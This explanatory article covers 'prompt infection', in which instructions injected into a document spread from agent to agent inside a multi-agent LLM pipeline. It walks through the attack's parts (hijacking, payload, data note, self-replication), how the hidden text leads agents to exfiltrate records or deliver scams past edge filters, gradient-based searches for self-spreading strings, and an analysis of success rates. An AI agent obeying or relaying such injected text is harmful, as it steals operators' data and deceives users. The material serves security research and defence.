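# Prompt infection: injected instructions that spread from agent to agent within one AI team

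## What is a multi-agent pipeline, and what is prompt injection?

Prompt infection is an attack on software in which several language models work together on one task. The attacker hides instructions in something the software will read, such as an email, a PDF or a web page. The first model to read them follows them and repeats them in its output, where the next model reads them too. Lee and Tiwari (2024) introduced the name in *Prompt Infection* and compared the attack to a computer virus. The attack exploits a weakness that language models also have when they work alone.

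A language model is a program that takes text and produces text that plausibly follows it. An agent is a language model that a developer has given a role, written instructions and often tools, which are programs it can call to open a file, search the web, query a database or run code. The model writes a call to a tool, the surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result as more text, and the model writes its next step from there. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* that "AI agent" has no precise definition, and that it often helps to think in degrees, with a system being more agentic when it can work from vaguer instructions and a person steps in less often.

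A multi-agent pipeline consists of several agents that handle one task by passing messages to each other. Triedman and colleagues write it as a directed graph, MAS = (A, C), where A = {A₁, …, Aₙ} is the set of agents and C is the set of connections between them. Designers expect a group of specialists, each with its own instructions and tools, to finish a complicated job more often than one generalist. Frameworks such as LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI supply the software that carries the messages.

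### Three agents and one PDF

Suppose a purchasing manager receives a supplier's new price list as a PDF. She gives it to her company's pipeline and asks for a chart comparing the new prices with last year's. Three agents share the work. The document reader opens the PDF and extracts products and prices. The database agent looks up what the company paid last year. The coder writes and runs a short program that draws the chart, which goes back to the manager. Lee and Tiwari used much the same three agents (a reader, an agent with access to stored data, and a coder) for the most demanding of their attack scenarios.

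Each agent works from four kinds of text: standing instructions from the operator (here, the company that set up the pipeline), a request from the user, results from tools, and messages from other agents.

| Agent | Operator's instructions | User's request | Tool results | Other agents' messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document reader | Extract facts from files | Compare prices and draw a chart | Full text of the PDF | None yet |
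| Database agent | Answer questions from the purchase records | The same request | Rows from the records | The reader's list of products and prices |
| Coder | Write and run short programs | The same request | Output of the program | The database agent's figures, perhaps also the reader's list |

The supplier wrote the text in one cell of this table, and the company has no control over what that text contains.

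Before the model processes any of this, the surrounding software joins the parts into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model works with. Most of that sequence usually comes from the operator. In *State of AI Engineering*, the monitoring company Datadog estimates that operators' standing instructions made up 69% of all input tokens in March 2026, using data from more than a thousand of its customers. Datadog estimated the token counts by dividing the number of characters by four. These instructions vary widely in length. Among the deployed systems surveyed in *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), 52% had instructions of under 500 tokens, while some had more than 10,000.

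### Orders and reading matter in one stream

Older software has a remedy for a similar problem. When a web shop looks up a customer's name in its database, a careful programmer sends the command and the name separately, so the database treats the name as a value whatever characters it contains. A language model has no separate channel for data. Special markers show where the operator's text ends and the user's begins, but they are tokens in the same sequence and affect the output only as far as the model has been trained to respond to them. Developers also train models to rank instructions by source, which makes a model less likely to follow instructions from the wrong source but doesn't rule it out.

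The content of a text also doesn't reliably show whether a model should follow the instructions in it. The supplier's price list might include an instruction to add 20% tax before comparing prices, and a good pipeline should act on it. The same list might include an instruction to report every price as lower than it is. The two instructions differ in who benefits and in whether the manager would approve, and the model has to guess at both from the text. A rule against following any instruction in a document would block the second one, but it would also spoil the comparison by leaving out the tax.

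Messages between agents make the guess harder, because many of them are meant to be orders. When the document reader tells the database agent to look up eleven products, the database agent does its job by complying. Paul and Nandy (2026) state in *Beyond Single-Model Injection* that agents cannot reliably tell injected instructions from other agents' legitimate messages when both arrive through the same text channel.

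### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or operator's. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types this text into the application. Perez and Ribeiro described this in 2022 for GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, and distinguished attacks that hijack the application's task from attacks that make the model reveal the operator's hidden instructions. Direct injection resembles jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get past a model's safeguards to obtain forbidden output, because the attacker in both cases is the person typing.

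*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) examined attacks on language models in which the user is not the attacker. Companies had begun to connect these models to search engines, email and documents, and the paper argued that such retrieval "blurs the line between *data* and *instructions*". In an attack it called indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in content that the model is likely to read later while working for someone else. The attacker needs no account on the victim's system and no direct contact with the model. The paper compared such a model processing untrusted text to a computer running arbitrary code.

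They sorted the delivery routes by how the text arrives. An attacker can plant it passively, on a web page or in a public code repository, and wait for a search or a coding assistant to pick it up. The attacker can also send it actively, for example in an email that an assistant program will process. Sometimes the user carries it in by copying text from a hostile site and pasting it into a chat. The text may be invisible to people but readable to the model, and a short first instruction may direct the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere. The purchasing manager's PDF fits the active route, because a supplier, or someone posing as one, sends the file and can expect a machine to read it.

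Greshake and colleagues adapted existing lists of computer threats to classify the possible damage. Their categories are theft of information, fraud, intrusion into connected systems, the spread of malware, manipulated content, and loss of availability, meaning the system becomes slow or useless. A false price in the reader's report would count as manipulated content. They also noted that an injected prompt could spread like a worm, for instance between email assistants that both read and send mail.

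The effect of an injection depends on what the model that reads it can do. An agent that can only read files can misreport them, but one that can also query the purchase records and run code connected to the internet could send those records out. The three-agent pipeline divides these abilities among three models, so the route that text takes between them matters a good deal.

### Who sees whose messages

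Lee and Tiwari distinguish global messaging, where every agent sees the team's complete message history, from local messaging, where an agent sees only part of the history, from agents that worked before it. In the example, the coder would have both the reader's list and the database agent's figures under global messaging, but only the figures the database agent passed on under strict local messaging.

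Designers have reasons to prefer the local kind. Each model processes less text, which takes less computation, and agents don't receive material unrelated to their tasks. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, uses this approach and can delegate work to subagents, which are additional agents with narrower roles. According to PHP Architect's *Claude Code Subagents* (2026), a subagent has its own instructions and tools and starts without the history of the main conversation.

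If a hostile sentence from the PDF ends up in the reader's message, every later agent receives it under global messaging. Under local messaging, the sentence reaches the coder only if the database agent repeats it.

### Three layouts

A second design choice concerns which agent acts next. Triedman and colleagues examined three common answers.

The simplest arrangement is a fixed chain, in which the developer sets the order of the agents in advance. Triedman and colleagues studied a circular version called round robin. Lee and Tiwari used a straight line, in which one agent read documents and then a strategist, a summariser, an editor and a writer each refined the previous agent's text. The purchasing pipeline as described so far is also a straight line.

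Many pipelines instead have a central orchestrator, an agent that decides at each step which of the others to call. The manager's request would go to the orchestrator, which would call the document reader and use its answer to choose the next agent. If the reader reported that the price list was a scanned image, the orchestrator might call the coder to run text-recognition software before calling the database agent. The order of calls can therefore change from one run to the next. Paul and Nandy's test system used an orchestrator and five specialist agents (for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output) to work through companies' financial filings.

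An orchestrator may also keep a task ledger, a record outside the conversation that it uses to check whether the team is still on task. The ledger helps on long jobs, where a team can lose track of its goal. Triedman and colleagues cite Magentic-One as an example and tested it as one of AutoGen's orchestrators.

With an orchestrator, two kinds of information travel between agents. Triedman and colleagues use "data" for the content of the work, such as the prices, the rows from the records and the chart, and "metadata" for status reports, error messages and progress updates. In the example, "the list is a scanned image" is metadata, and it determined which agent acted next. In a fixed chain, such reports don't affect the order, although the agents still read whatever text they receive.

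### How common such pipelines are in 2026

The most direct figure comes from Deloitte's *path to agentic transformation*, which surveyed 501 leaders at US organisations between April and June 2026. Of these, 15% said their organisation used several coordinated agents at scale. Another 43% were extending agents across functions, and 42% were testing small numbers or had a few deployments under way. Every organisation in the sample was at least piloting agents, so the share using coordinated agents at scale must be lower among all companies. News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) dates the report to August and adds that only 26% of the leaders considered their risk, security and governance ready for agents.

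Other sources give only partial evidence of how common multi-agent systems are. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents at large organisations reported scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but this includes agents that work alone. The data company Databricks claims that multi-agent workflows on its platform grew by 327%, with a supervisor agent as the most popular type (Techzine, *Multi-agent systems set to dominate IT environments in 2026*). This is a vendor's figure about its own customers, and without a starting level it gives little idea of how many such workflows exist. Datadog, by contrast, found that 59% of requests to agentic applications made only one service call, and concluded that most agents are still "monolithic", although service calls are only an indirect measure of how many agents took part.

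The agent teams in use tend to be simple. Pan and colleagues interviewed the developers of 20 deployed systems in 2025 and found that 16 used predefined workflows, though some of these had only a single agent. Cost is one reason to keep them simple. Products such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex let a main agent delegate to several subagents at once, and *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Zhang, 2026) compared this setup with a single agent at building whole programs. On randomly drawn tasks, the subagents raised the share of passed tests by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at up to 3.8 times the cost. The gain was larger on hard tasks. Deloitte's respondents still expect growth. Of them, 25% think most of their agents will coordinate across functions within two years, and 58% think so within four years.

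### The shielded agents

Lee and Tiwari describe a widespread assumption that multi-agent systems are inherently safer because of their distributed design. The purchasing pipeline shows why this seems plausible. Only the document reader opens files from outside, and it has no access to the purchase records. The database agent has that access but reads only the company's own data and messages from the other agents. The coder can run programs, and perhaps reach the internet, but it never sees the PDF. An attacker who wants the records sent out needs the abilities of all three agents, but the hostile text directly reaches only the document reader. The operator can also concentrate its checks on the one place where outside content enters.

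This protection is weaker than it looks, because the document reader writes its message to the database agent from the PDF. The supplier's file shapes the wording of that message, and the database agent is there to fulfil the reader's requests. Paul and Nandy stress that a filter at the edge of the system never inspects these internal messages. However, the reader's task is to extract products and prices, so if it does its job properly, it leaves the hostile sentence out of its report and the database agent never sees it. The attacker therefore has to get the reader to pass the instruction on, for example by including in the hidden text an order to repeat it.

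When Lee and Tiwari took up the problem, they thought prompt injection could easily compromise a single agent, but it was much less clear to them whether the attack could spread to shielded agents. In the example, the question is whether a sentence in the supplier's PDF can take control of the database agent and the coder, which never open the file.

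## How does one document take over agent after agent?

The attack that Lee and Tiwari published in October 2024 reaches the database agent and the coder through a single block of text that every agent follows and copies into its own output. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi presented a similar worm, Morris II, in March 2024, but it spread by email between the AI assistants of different users rather than inside one team.

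### The four parts of the injected text

Lee and Tiwari's text combines prompt hijacking, a payload, a data note and self-replication.

Prompt hijacking makes the agent set aside its operator's instructions and follow the injected ones. Without it, the document reader would treat the rest of the text as part of the price list, extract the products and prices, and probably drop everything else as irrelevant. It might also mention in its report that the file contains strange instructions, which would alert the manager. Each agent has its own operator's instructions, so the hijacking has to succeed again with each one. The same words must work on an agent that extracts facts from files and on one that answers questions from a database.

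The payload describes the harmful act. All the agents receive the same text, so the attacker writes a single payload with a job for each role or tool, which requires some idea of which agents the team contains. In the example, any agent that can query the purchase records collects them, and any agent that can run programs sends them out. An agent that can do neither only passes the text on. An infection without a payload would steal nothing, but agents that spend their turns copying hostile text don't do their normal work. Lee and Tiwari count disruption of the whole system among the dangers.

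The data note is a passage where each agent can add information for later agents. In the example, the database agent and the coder share no storage, so the coder has only what arrives in its messages. Under strict local messaging, a coder without the note would receive the order to send out the records but not the records themselves. The note matters less under global messaging, because the coder may find the records elsewhere in the team's history. An attacker who only wants to show the user a false message doesn't need the note.

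Self-replication is the instruction to write out the complete text again, including the note in its current state. Without it, the attacker controls only the agent that reads the document and can do little more than falsify the price list or perhaps influence the next agent.

### How the purchase records leave the company

In the purchasing pipeline, with local messaging, Lee and Tiwari's data-theft case would run as follows.

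| Agent | What it reads | What it does | Data note afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document reader | The PDF with the hidden text | Copies the hidden text into its report | Empty |
| Database agent | The reader's report | Looks up purchase records, adds them to the note, copies the text | Purchase records |
| Coder | The database agent's message | Writes and runs a program that sends the note's contents to the attacker's server | No longer needed |

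Each agent uses only the access that its operator gave it. An operator who checked each agent's permissions separately would find nothing wrong, because no single agent has both the records and a connection to the outside. The data note carries the records from the agent that has them to the agent that can send them out.

The order of the agents matters. If the coder worked before the database agent, the note would still be empty when it reached the coder. The theft would then fail in a straight chain, but it could succeed in a round robin, where the coder gets another turn. In a team with an orchestrator, the attacker also has to influence which agent acts next, which Triedman and colleagues did with false status reports.

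The amount of data a note can carry is also limited, because the database agent has to write out every record as text and the coder has to read it all. At thirty tokens per record, a thousand records come to 30,000 tokens, and a model asked to copy that much text may well shorten it. The method works better for small, valuable items such as passwords or account numbers than for whole databases.

The manager might notice the attack if her chart never arrives. To avoid this, an attacker has to write a payload that lets the coder draw the chart as well as send the records.

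A later attack used a growing note to collect the team's design. In *IP Leakage Attacks Targeting LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), the attacker puts the injected text into a query to someone else's multi-agent system. Each agent adds its name and task to the note, leaves room for the next agent's entry, and copies the whole text into its output. In the paper's example, the first agent recorded that it analysed users' coding problems and decided whether a question needed another agent's expertise. The attacker doesn't need to plant a malicious agent or gain special access. If a team also accepts queries from the public, an attacker could use this method to learn which roles a payload should address.

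### When the harmful message is meant for the user

In the scam, malware and false-content cases, the attacker targets the person who reads the final answer. Lee and Tiwari used their chain of five agents for these cases, starting with a document reader and ending with a writer. The infected document reader copies the injected text into its output, and the next three agents pass it on instead of refining the previous agent's work. The writer doesn't copy the injected text and produces only the harmful message.

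This last step hides the attack. If the writer also copied the injected text, the user would see a block of instructions addressed to language models, which even a careless reader would find odd. Without that text, the message looks like normal output from the user's own software.

In the purchasing example, the scam could be a notice that the supplier has a new bank account and that the next payment should go there. The malware version could offer a link to a "full comparison" that installs harmful software when the manager opens it. The false content could be prices in the chart that are lower than the supplier's real ones. The manager may trust any of these more than an email from the supplier, because they reach her through a tool her company runs.

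By infecting every agent, the attacker keeps ordinary edits from spoiling the message before it reaches the user. If only the first agent, the reader, were infected, it could put the false bank details in its report, and the other agents might pass them along like any other fact. But a summariser cuts whatever looks unimportant, and an editor may remove a notice unrelated to the task. Infecting every agent matters least for false prices, because the database agent and the coder already expect prices from the reader.

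The concealed last step only works if the final agent can identify itself as final. All agents receive the same text, so the attacker has to tie the instruction to stop copying to a role, such as the writer. That is easy in a fixed chain whose roles the attacker knows. With an orchestrator, an agent may be unable to determine whether its answer goes to the user or to another agent. If an agent stops copying too early, the agents after it receive a plain scam message that they may edit or drop. If no agent stops, the user sees the injected text.

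### From n functions to one

Lee and Tiwari use the term "recursive collapse" for what happens to the team as a whole. Before the attack, every agent does a different job. If x is the document, n is the number of agents and fᵢ is the job of agent i, a straight chain produces the final answer

y = fₙ(… f₂(f₁(x)) …).

In the purchasing pipeline, f₁ extracts the prices, f₂ looks up last year's prices and f₃ draws the chart.

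After the attack, each agent receives a pair (I, D). I is the injected instruction, which contains the hijacking, the payload and the order to copy. D is the data note. It starts out empty, so D₀ = ∅. Every infected agent then applies the same function g:

g(I, Dᵢ₋₁) = (I, Dᵢ), where Dᵢ = Dᵢ₋₁ + cᵢ.

Here cᵢ is whatever agent i adds to the note, which may be nothing. After n agents, the result is

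gⁿ(I, D₀) = (I, c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ).

The n different functions have become one function applied n times. Each step leaves I unchanged, and only D grows. In the data-theft case, c₁ is empty and c₂ contains the purchase records, so the coder receives (I, D₂) and can send D₂ out. When the attack targets the user, the last agent applies a different function h, which returns only the harmful message, so the user receives h(gⁿ⁻¹(I, D₀)).

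What an agent can add to the note depends on its tools, so g varies from agent to agent, a difference the formula leaves out. The attacker decides what each agent does, but the agents keep their different abilities, and the theft depends on those differences. Three copies of the document reader could pass the infection along indefinitely without reaching the purchase records.

The formula also assumes that I survives each step. This is not guaranteed, because a language model generates its output anew and may shorten or reword the text. A reworded order can still be effective. But if agent i drops the order to copy, the infection stops at agent i+1, which may still carry out the payload. If agent i drops the injected text altogether, agent i+1 does its own job, fᵢ₊₁.

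In some systems, the software does part of the copying. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) separates attacks that spread through a shared memory, which stores incoming text word for word, from attacks in which an agent adopts a goal and passes it on itself. Global messaging also relies partly on software to spread the attack, because the framework delivers the document reader's infected message to every later agent.

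### Handing over a single order

Lee and Tiwari also tested a non-replicating version, in which the hidden text in the PDF makes the document reader give the next agent one order without copying the rest of the text. For example, the reader's report might ask the database agent to include the supplier accounts in its answer. The database agent may well comply without being hijacked itself.

Reaching the coder this way is harder. The reader would have to tell the database agent to tell the coder to send the accounts out, and each additional agent would need another order inside the previous one. If Iᵢ is the instruction that agent i receives, then in a non-replicating attack each Iᵢ₊₁ is a fragment of Iᵢ, and the instruction shrinks until nothing remains to pass on. In a self-replicating attack, Iᵢ₊₁ = Iᵢ as long as the copying works, so the same text can take over three agents or thirty.

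Agents further down the chain also never receive the hijacking text, so they will follow the order only if it looks like normal teamwork. "Include the accounts" could pass for a routine request, but "send them to this outside address" is much more conspicuous. On the other hand, a single order is short, and a model that would garble a long text may still relay one sentence correctly. Global messaging also removes much of the difficulty, because the agent that reads the document can send everyone a single message with an order for each agent.

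### What a text needs in order to keep spreading

Self-replication works only if the agents actually do the copying. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Infecting LLM Agents via Generalizable Adversarial Attack*, asked when an attack that reaches one agent will eventually compromise all of them. They considered a group of agents that repeatedly exchange messages to complete a task, with only one agent exposed to the attacker's text at the start. For the attack to reach the whole group, the text must make agents repeat it with high probability whatever their memory contains. In symbols, if s is the text and c is everything else in an agent's context, then

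P(the agent's output contains s | c, s) ≥ 1 − ε

has to hold for a small ε and for nearly every c that occurs in the team.

Each hop must be very likely to succeed for the infection to spread far, because the probabilities multiply. If each hop succeeds independently with probability p, the infection survives k hops with probability pᵏ. The purchasing pipeline has two hops between agents, so an infection that has taken over the document reader reaches the coder 90% of the time if p = 0.95 and 49% of the time if p = 0.7. Over ten hops, the figures are 60% and 3%. Real hops aren't independent or equally likely to succeed, but a modest weakness in the copying still matters much more in a long chain than in a short one.

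The harder half of the condition is "whatever their memory contains". The attacker usually can't see the operator's instructions, the user's request or the messages the agents have exchanged, all of which differ from agent to agent and change as the conversation grows. A text that makes a model repeat it after one request may fail when the same model receives another. Yu and colleagues therefore call this requirement generalisation across contexts.

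In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had already stated a similar "for any context" condition for images. They studied agents that can view images and store them in memory, and found that one manipulated image could compromise nearly all agents in a simulated population exponentially fast. They acknowledged that the images they could make don't meet the condition perfectly.

Yu and colleagues searched for suitable text automatically, using a method they call the Generalizable Infectious Gradient Attack, or GIGA. In a gradient attack on a language model, the attacker starts from an arbitrary string and uses the model's internal values to estimate which changes would make the desired output more likely. The attacker makes the most promising changes and repeats this many times. The attacker usually needs access to the model's internals, although the resulting strings sometimes work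 on other models. For a self-spreading string, the desired output contains the string itself, and the search has to favor strings that achieve this in many contexts.

Yu and colleagues report that GIGA spread such strings across large collections of models, whereas existing search methods often failed to find suitable ones. They report that it also got past a defence that rewrites incoming text to destroy adversarial strings. This makes sense if a language model does the rewriting, since that model also reads the string and can repeat it like any agent.

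However, a string that spreads well may be a poor tool for theft. Papadopoulos and colleagues observe that a model reproduces such adversarial strings as soon as they enter its context, but that the strings also stop the agent from doing anything else. In the recursion above, I would then be copied at every hop while D stayed empty, because the database agent would pass the string to the coder without looking up any records. An attacker who wants the purchase records needs text that leaves the agents able to use their tools, as Lee and Tiwari's readable instructions are meant to do.

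Papadopoulos and colleagues searched for such text differently. A language model rewrote a pool of candidate texts over several generations, and the search favoured the ones that spread best among six agents working on a shared coding project. The first infected agent received the text from its operator's instructions, not from a document, and could spread it only by sending messages. Texts that evolved in a team where this agent could write to everyone did much worse when it could write to only one other agent. The failures came when that second agent had to pass the idea on to the rest. This is what one would expect if the search had mostly rewarded persuading an agent, and much less making that agent persuade others.

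When agents choose what to read, injected instructions must get read as well as copied. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) examines agents that infect each other through shared files, and it describes each infection with two probabilities. "Encounter" is the probability that an uninfected agent opens a file carrying the attacker's goal, and "conversion" is the probability that the agent then adopts that goal. When agents pass messages along a straight chain, encounter is almost certain because each agent has to read what the previous one wrote. With shared files, encounter can take a long time, but the files remain available to infect later readers. In one run, a single file kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps and caused 22 of the run's 30 infections.

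*A Troublemaker with Contagious Jailbreak Makes Chaos in Honest Towns* (2025) addresses both obstacles. In its experiments, one attacking agent tries to mislead a society of agents that retrieve earlier messages from memory. The attacker's influence tended to fade in large groups and in groups where some agents couldn't talk to each other, an effect the paper calls "toxicity disappearing". To counter this, the attack adds two optimised pieces of text to the attacker's message. One makes agents more likely to retrieve the message from memory, and the other makes them replicate it. The paper reports improvements of 24% when the agents formed a line, 19% when they formed a star around a central agent, and 53% in a group of 100.

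Injections may spread poorly through pipelines whose agents summarise. In an undated status report on SoS-VO, a website for security research, Mahoney, Erichson and Wei describe using Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a widely used gradient attack, to optimise strings so that the agents in between would preserve the injected content and pass it on. The attack worked in very shallow systems but did worse in systems with two or more layers, where agents often diluted or removed the injected text.

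The status report gives no success rates, so the size of the drop is unclear. Its finding is still hard to reconcile with the success that Yu and colleagues report, though the search methods and the agents' tasks differ. In Yu and colleagues' setting, agents exchange messages over many rounds, whereas a summariser has to decide what to leave out every time it writes. Mahoney, Erichson and Wei concluded that small improvements to existing algorithms would not be enough to compromise larger systems, and that attackers would need methods that exploit how a team coordinates its work.

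## How often did the infection get through in the first experiments?

In Lee and Tiwari's experiments, a text that told every agent to copy it onward usually succeeded more often than a text that gave a single order. The exception was data theft in larger teams whose agents all saw the same message history. Where agents saw only part of the history, only the self-copying text reliably got past the second agent.

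*Breaking Agents* (2024) had already measured how often an attacker who controls one agent can disrupt the agents connected to it. In one test, an agent that reads data tables supplied information to an agent that handles a Gmail account, and the attack manipulated the Gmail agent in about 80% of cases. The paper concluded that a fairly robust agent can still pass the attack on to a more susceptible one. That test covered a single hop from an agent the attacker already controlled, whereas Lee and Tiwari started with a document and added more agents to the team.

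### A chain, 120 requests and planted text

Lee and Tiwari tested the attack on their straight chain, varying the number of agents, the messaging mode and the model. They reported results separately for the two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The researchers prepared 120 user instructions for agents that read email, PDFs or web pages. For scams, malware and false content, they combined these with attack phrases into 360 different pairs, or one phrase of each kind per instruction. They made up the emails and PDFs and put the injected text in them. In the web cases, the agents could visit real addresses, but the test software added the injected text after retrieving the page, so no live website carried the attack.

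To test data theft, the researchers invented a list of people, with their names, occupations, email addresses and phone numbers, and stored it in a CSV file (a table saved as plain text). A CSV reader did the job that the database agent does in the purchasing pipeline.

Each attack had a self-replicating and a non-replicating version. Comparing them doesn't completely isolate the effect of copying, because in the non-replicating version the later agents also never receive the hijacking text.

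### What counted as success

Lee and Tiwari used one definition of success for data theft and another for the harms aimed at the user.

| | Scam, malware or false content | Data theft |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The final agent produces the harmful message and leaves out the injected text | The first agent falls, the CSV reader fetches the data, and the coder writes a web request that would send them to the attacker |
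| Failure despite some progress | The user sees the harmful message together with the injected text | The CSV reader fetches the data but the coder writes no such request |
| Not part of the test | Whether a user would believe the message | Whether the company's network would let the request through |

Under these definitions, data theft is harder to achieve than a scam, because three agents must each do a specific job. A scam succeeds when the last agent writes the right message, even if some of the agents in between ignored the attack. A lower success rate for theft therefore wouldn't show that models protect data more carefully than they protect users.

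The rule for scams is also strict in one respect, because it counts an attack as a failure if the false payment notice arrives with a block of strange instructions underneath, even though the user might still pay. The rule for theft, however, counts an attack as successful once the request is written. In the purchasing pipeline, an attack would count as successful even if the company kept its records safe by blocking its coder from reaching unknown addresses.

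### Results with a shared history

With global messaging, the self-replicating version did better than the non-replicating one in most of the tests with scams, malware and false content. Lee and Tiwari report that its success rate was 13.92% higher for GPT-4o and that it was 209% more effective for GPT-3.5. Results were similar across the three harms, which they attribute to the attacks differing only in the attack phrase.

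Data theft went differently. The self-replicating version did better with three agents, but the non-replicating version overtook it as the team grew and led by 8.48% on average. Lee and Tiwari suggest this happened because theft is already complicated. The agents have to retrieve, transfer and process data, and copying the injected text gives each of them another step to get wrong.

That explanation fits the messaging mode. The framework already delivers the document reader's order to every later agent, so copying adds work that delivery doesn't require. That work grows with the team, because each additional agent has another text to reproduce. It is less clear why copying still helped with scams. Perhaps the hijacking text reached the final agent intact and so pushed it harder to abandon its normal job than a bare order would have. Lee and Tiwari didn't test this separately.

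### Per cent of what?

Each of these percentages is the difference between two success rates. Lee and Tiwari state the differences in their text but show the underlying rates only in charts. A difference of 10% can mean ten percentage points, as between 50% and 60%, or a relative gain of a tenth, as between 50% and 55%.

The 209% gain for GPT-3.5 must be relative, because no success rate can rise by 209 percentage points. If the non-replicating attack succeeded at a rate of b, the self-replicating attack succeeded at a rate of 3.09b. That rate can't exceed 100%, so b was at most 32%. If 209% is an average of gains at different team lengths, this limit holds for at least one of those lengths.

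The figure for GPT-4o is probably relative too, because Lee and Tiwari give it in the same sentence and as the same kind of comparison. If so, the non-replicating version succeeded at most 88% of the time, and the gain was at most 12 percentage points. Their wording doesn't make clear whether the 8.48% for data theft and the "about 20%" by which local messaging lowered success are relative or in percentage points.

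The following table shows how much the reading matters, using made-up starting rates.

| Reported difference | Assumed starting rate | Result if relative | Result if percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, gain of 13.92% from replication | 60% | 68% | 74% |
| GPT-3.5, gain of 209% from replication | 20% | 62% | Impossible |
| Data theft, lead of 8.48% for the non-replicating version | 60% | 65% | 68% |
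| Local messaging, loss of about 20% | 60% | 48% | 40% |

Each result points in the same direction on either reading, and only the loss under local messaging changes much. In their defence tests, Lee and Tiwari found that some simple defences let nearly all attacks through, which also suggests that undefended attacks usually succeeded.

The small differences also need some caution because Lee and Tiwari give no error margins for them. If each version of the data-theft attack had 120 independent attempts and succeeded about half the time, chance alone could produce a gap of up to 13 percentage points between the two rates in 95% of repetitions. An average over several team lengths varies less, but a lead of 8.48% is still not a secure finding. With 360 attempts for each version, the margin shrinks to about 7 points. The gain for GPT-4o may or may not exceed that, depending on the starting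 rate. The gain for GPT-3.5 probably does, unless the non-replicating version almost never worked.

### Results when agents see only part of the history

The self-replicating version succeeded about 20% less often under local messaging than under global messaging. Lee and Tiwari expected this, because a single agent that doesn't pass the text on stops the attack.

The non-replicating version rarely compromised more than two agents, so it was particularly weak at data theft, which requires compromising three. Lee and Tiwari conclude that self-replication is the only scalable way to compromise more than two agents when messaging is local.

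Much of this result follows from the design, because the single order doesn't mention a third agent. The experiment does show that a self-replicating text can get past the second agent, which Lee and Tiwari had not taken for granted. It doesn't show how far a more elaborate non-replicating attack would have reached, because their baseline didn't include orders nested inside one another.

### The arithmetic of a chain

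If an infection gets through each passage independently with probability p, it gets through n passages with probability pⁿ, as with the two hops of the purchasing pipeline.

| Chance per passage | 2 passages | 5 passages | 10 passages | 20 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 64% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 0.90 | 81% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

A team of five agents has four hops, but the document also has to take over the first agent, so the infection must get through five steps. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 59% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 95% of the time. Raising the chance per step from 90% to 99% adds 17 percentage points to the attack's success rate in a chain of two steps and 70 points in a chain of twenty.

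The formula also shows how often each agent can fail to repeat the text. Yu and colleagues' condition is that each agent repeats it with probability at least 1 − ε. Because (1 − ε)ⁿ is never less than 1 − nε, an ε of 0.05/n is low enough for the attack to succeed at least 95% of the time. That allows a failure rate of 1% per passage for five passages and 0.5% for ten. The 80% that *Breaking Agents* measured between two agents would be far too low for this, although its attack had a different goal. The formula also predicts the fading in deeper systems that Mahoney, Erichson and Wei described on SoS-VO, if their strings had a modest chance of getting through each passage.

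The success rate for a whole chain gives only an average chance per passage, which hides differences between attacks and between agents. If all five agents in a local chain were infected in half of all attempts, that average would be the fifth root of 0.5, or 87%. Now suppose half of the injected texts succeed at every passage and the other half succeed 80% of the time. The average chance is 90%, which would give a success rate of 59% over five passages if all texts worked equally well. With the two kinds of text, the rate is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8⁵, or 66%. A long chain is somewhat easier to infect than the average suggests because the texts that work well keep working. Agents that run on the same model probably produce this pattern, since a text that persuades one of them has a good chance of persuading the next.

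### Why shared history breaks the rule

With global messaging, the summariser can ignore the injected text completely, and the writer will still read it in the document reader's message.

What matters then is the number of agents whose cooperation the harm requires, and the length of the chain drops out of the formula. Let m be that number, including the first agent. If each of these agents falls with probability p when it reads the injected text, the attack succeeds with probability

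P = pᵐ,

and m stays the same however many other agents the team has. For a scam, the reader has to repeat the text and the final agent has to produce the message, so m = 2. For data theft, m = 3. With p = 0.9 and five agents, this simple model gives the following rates.

| | Local messaging | Global messaging |
|---|---|---|
| Scam | 0.9⁵ = 59% | 0.9² = 81% |
| Data theft | 0.9⁵ = 59% | 0.9³ = 73% |

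The gap of 22 points for a scam is close to Lee and Tiwari's "about 20%", but 0.9 is only an illustrative value, and in a team of three the gap would be 8 points. The model also doesn't include the possibility that several infected messages in one history may persuade an agent more strongly than one copy would. Nor does it include the clean messages, or even warnings, that a resisting agent may write and the others then read alongside the infected one.

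Shared history does not help the attacker infect the first agent. If the document reader ignores the hidden text, the attack fails in both modes.

### A town of up to fifty agents

Agents in a chain interact in a fixed order, but agents in games and social simulations do not. Lee and Tiwari therefore simulated a small town of 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 agents, all running on GPT-4o, that talked in random pairs. Each pair had four exchanges per turn. One agent was infected from the start because Lee and Tiwari had replaced its original instructions, so the experiment tests how an infection spreads between agents but not how a document would start one.

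The number of infected agents first grew roughly exponentially and then levelled off, a pattern called logistic growth. At the beginning, nearly everyone a carrier meets is uninfected, so the number of carriers grows in proportion to itself. Later, carriers mostly meet other carriers, and those conversations infect nobody. In symbols, if N is the number of agents and β is the rate of spread, the number infected after t turns is

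I(t) = N / (1 + (N − 1)e^(−βt)).

The infection reached every agent after 4.7 turns in the town of 10 and after 6.3 turns in the town of 20, which Lee and Tiwari express as 47% and 31.5% of the number of agents. They give only percentages for the larger towns: 23.3% for 30 agents, 24.2% for 40 and 21.4% for 50. If these are also turns divided by agents, the infection took about 7.0, 9.7 and 10.7 turns.

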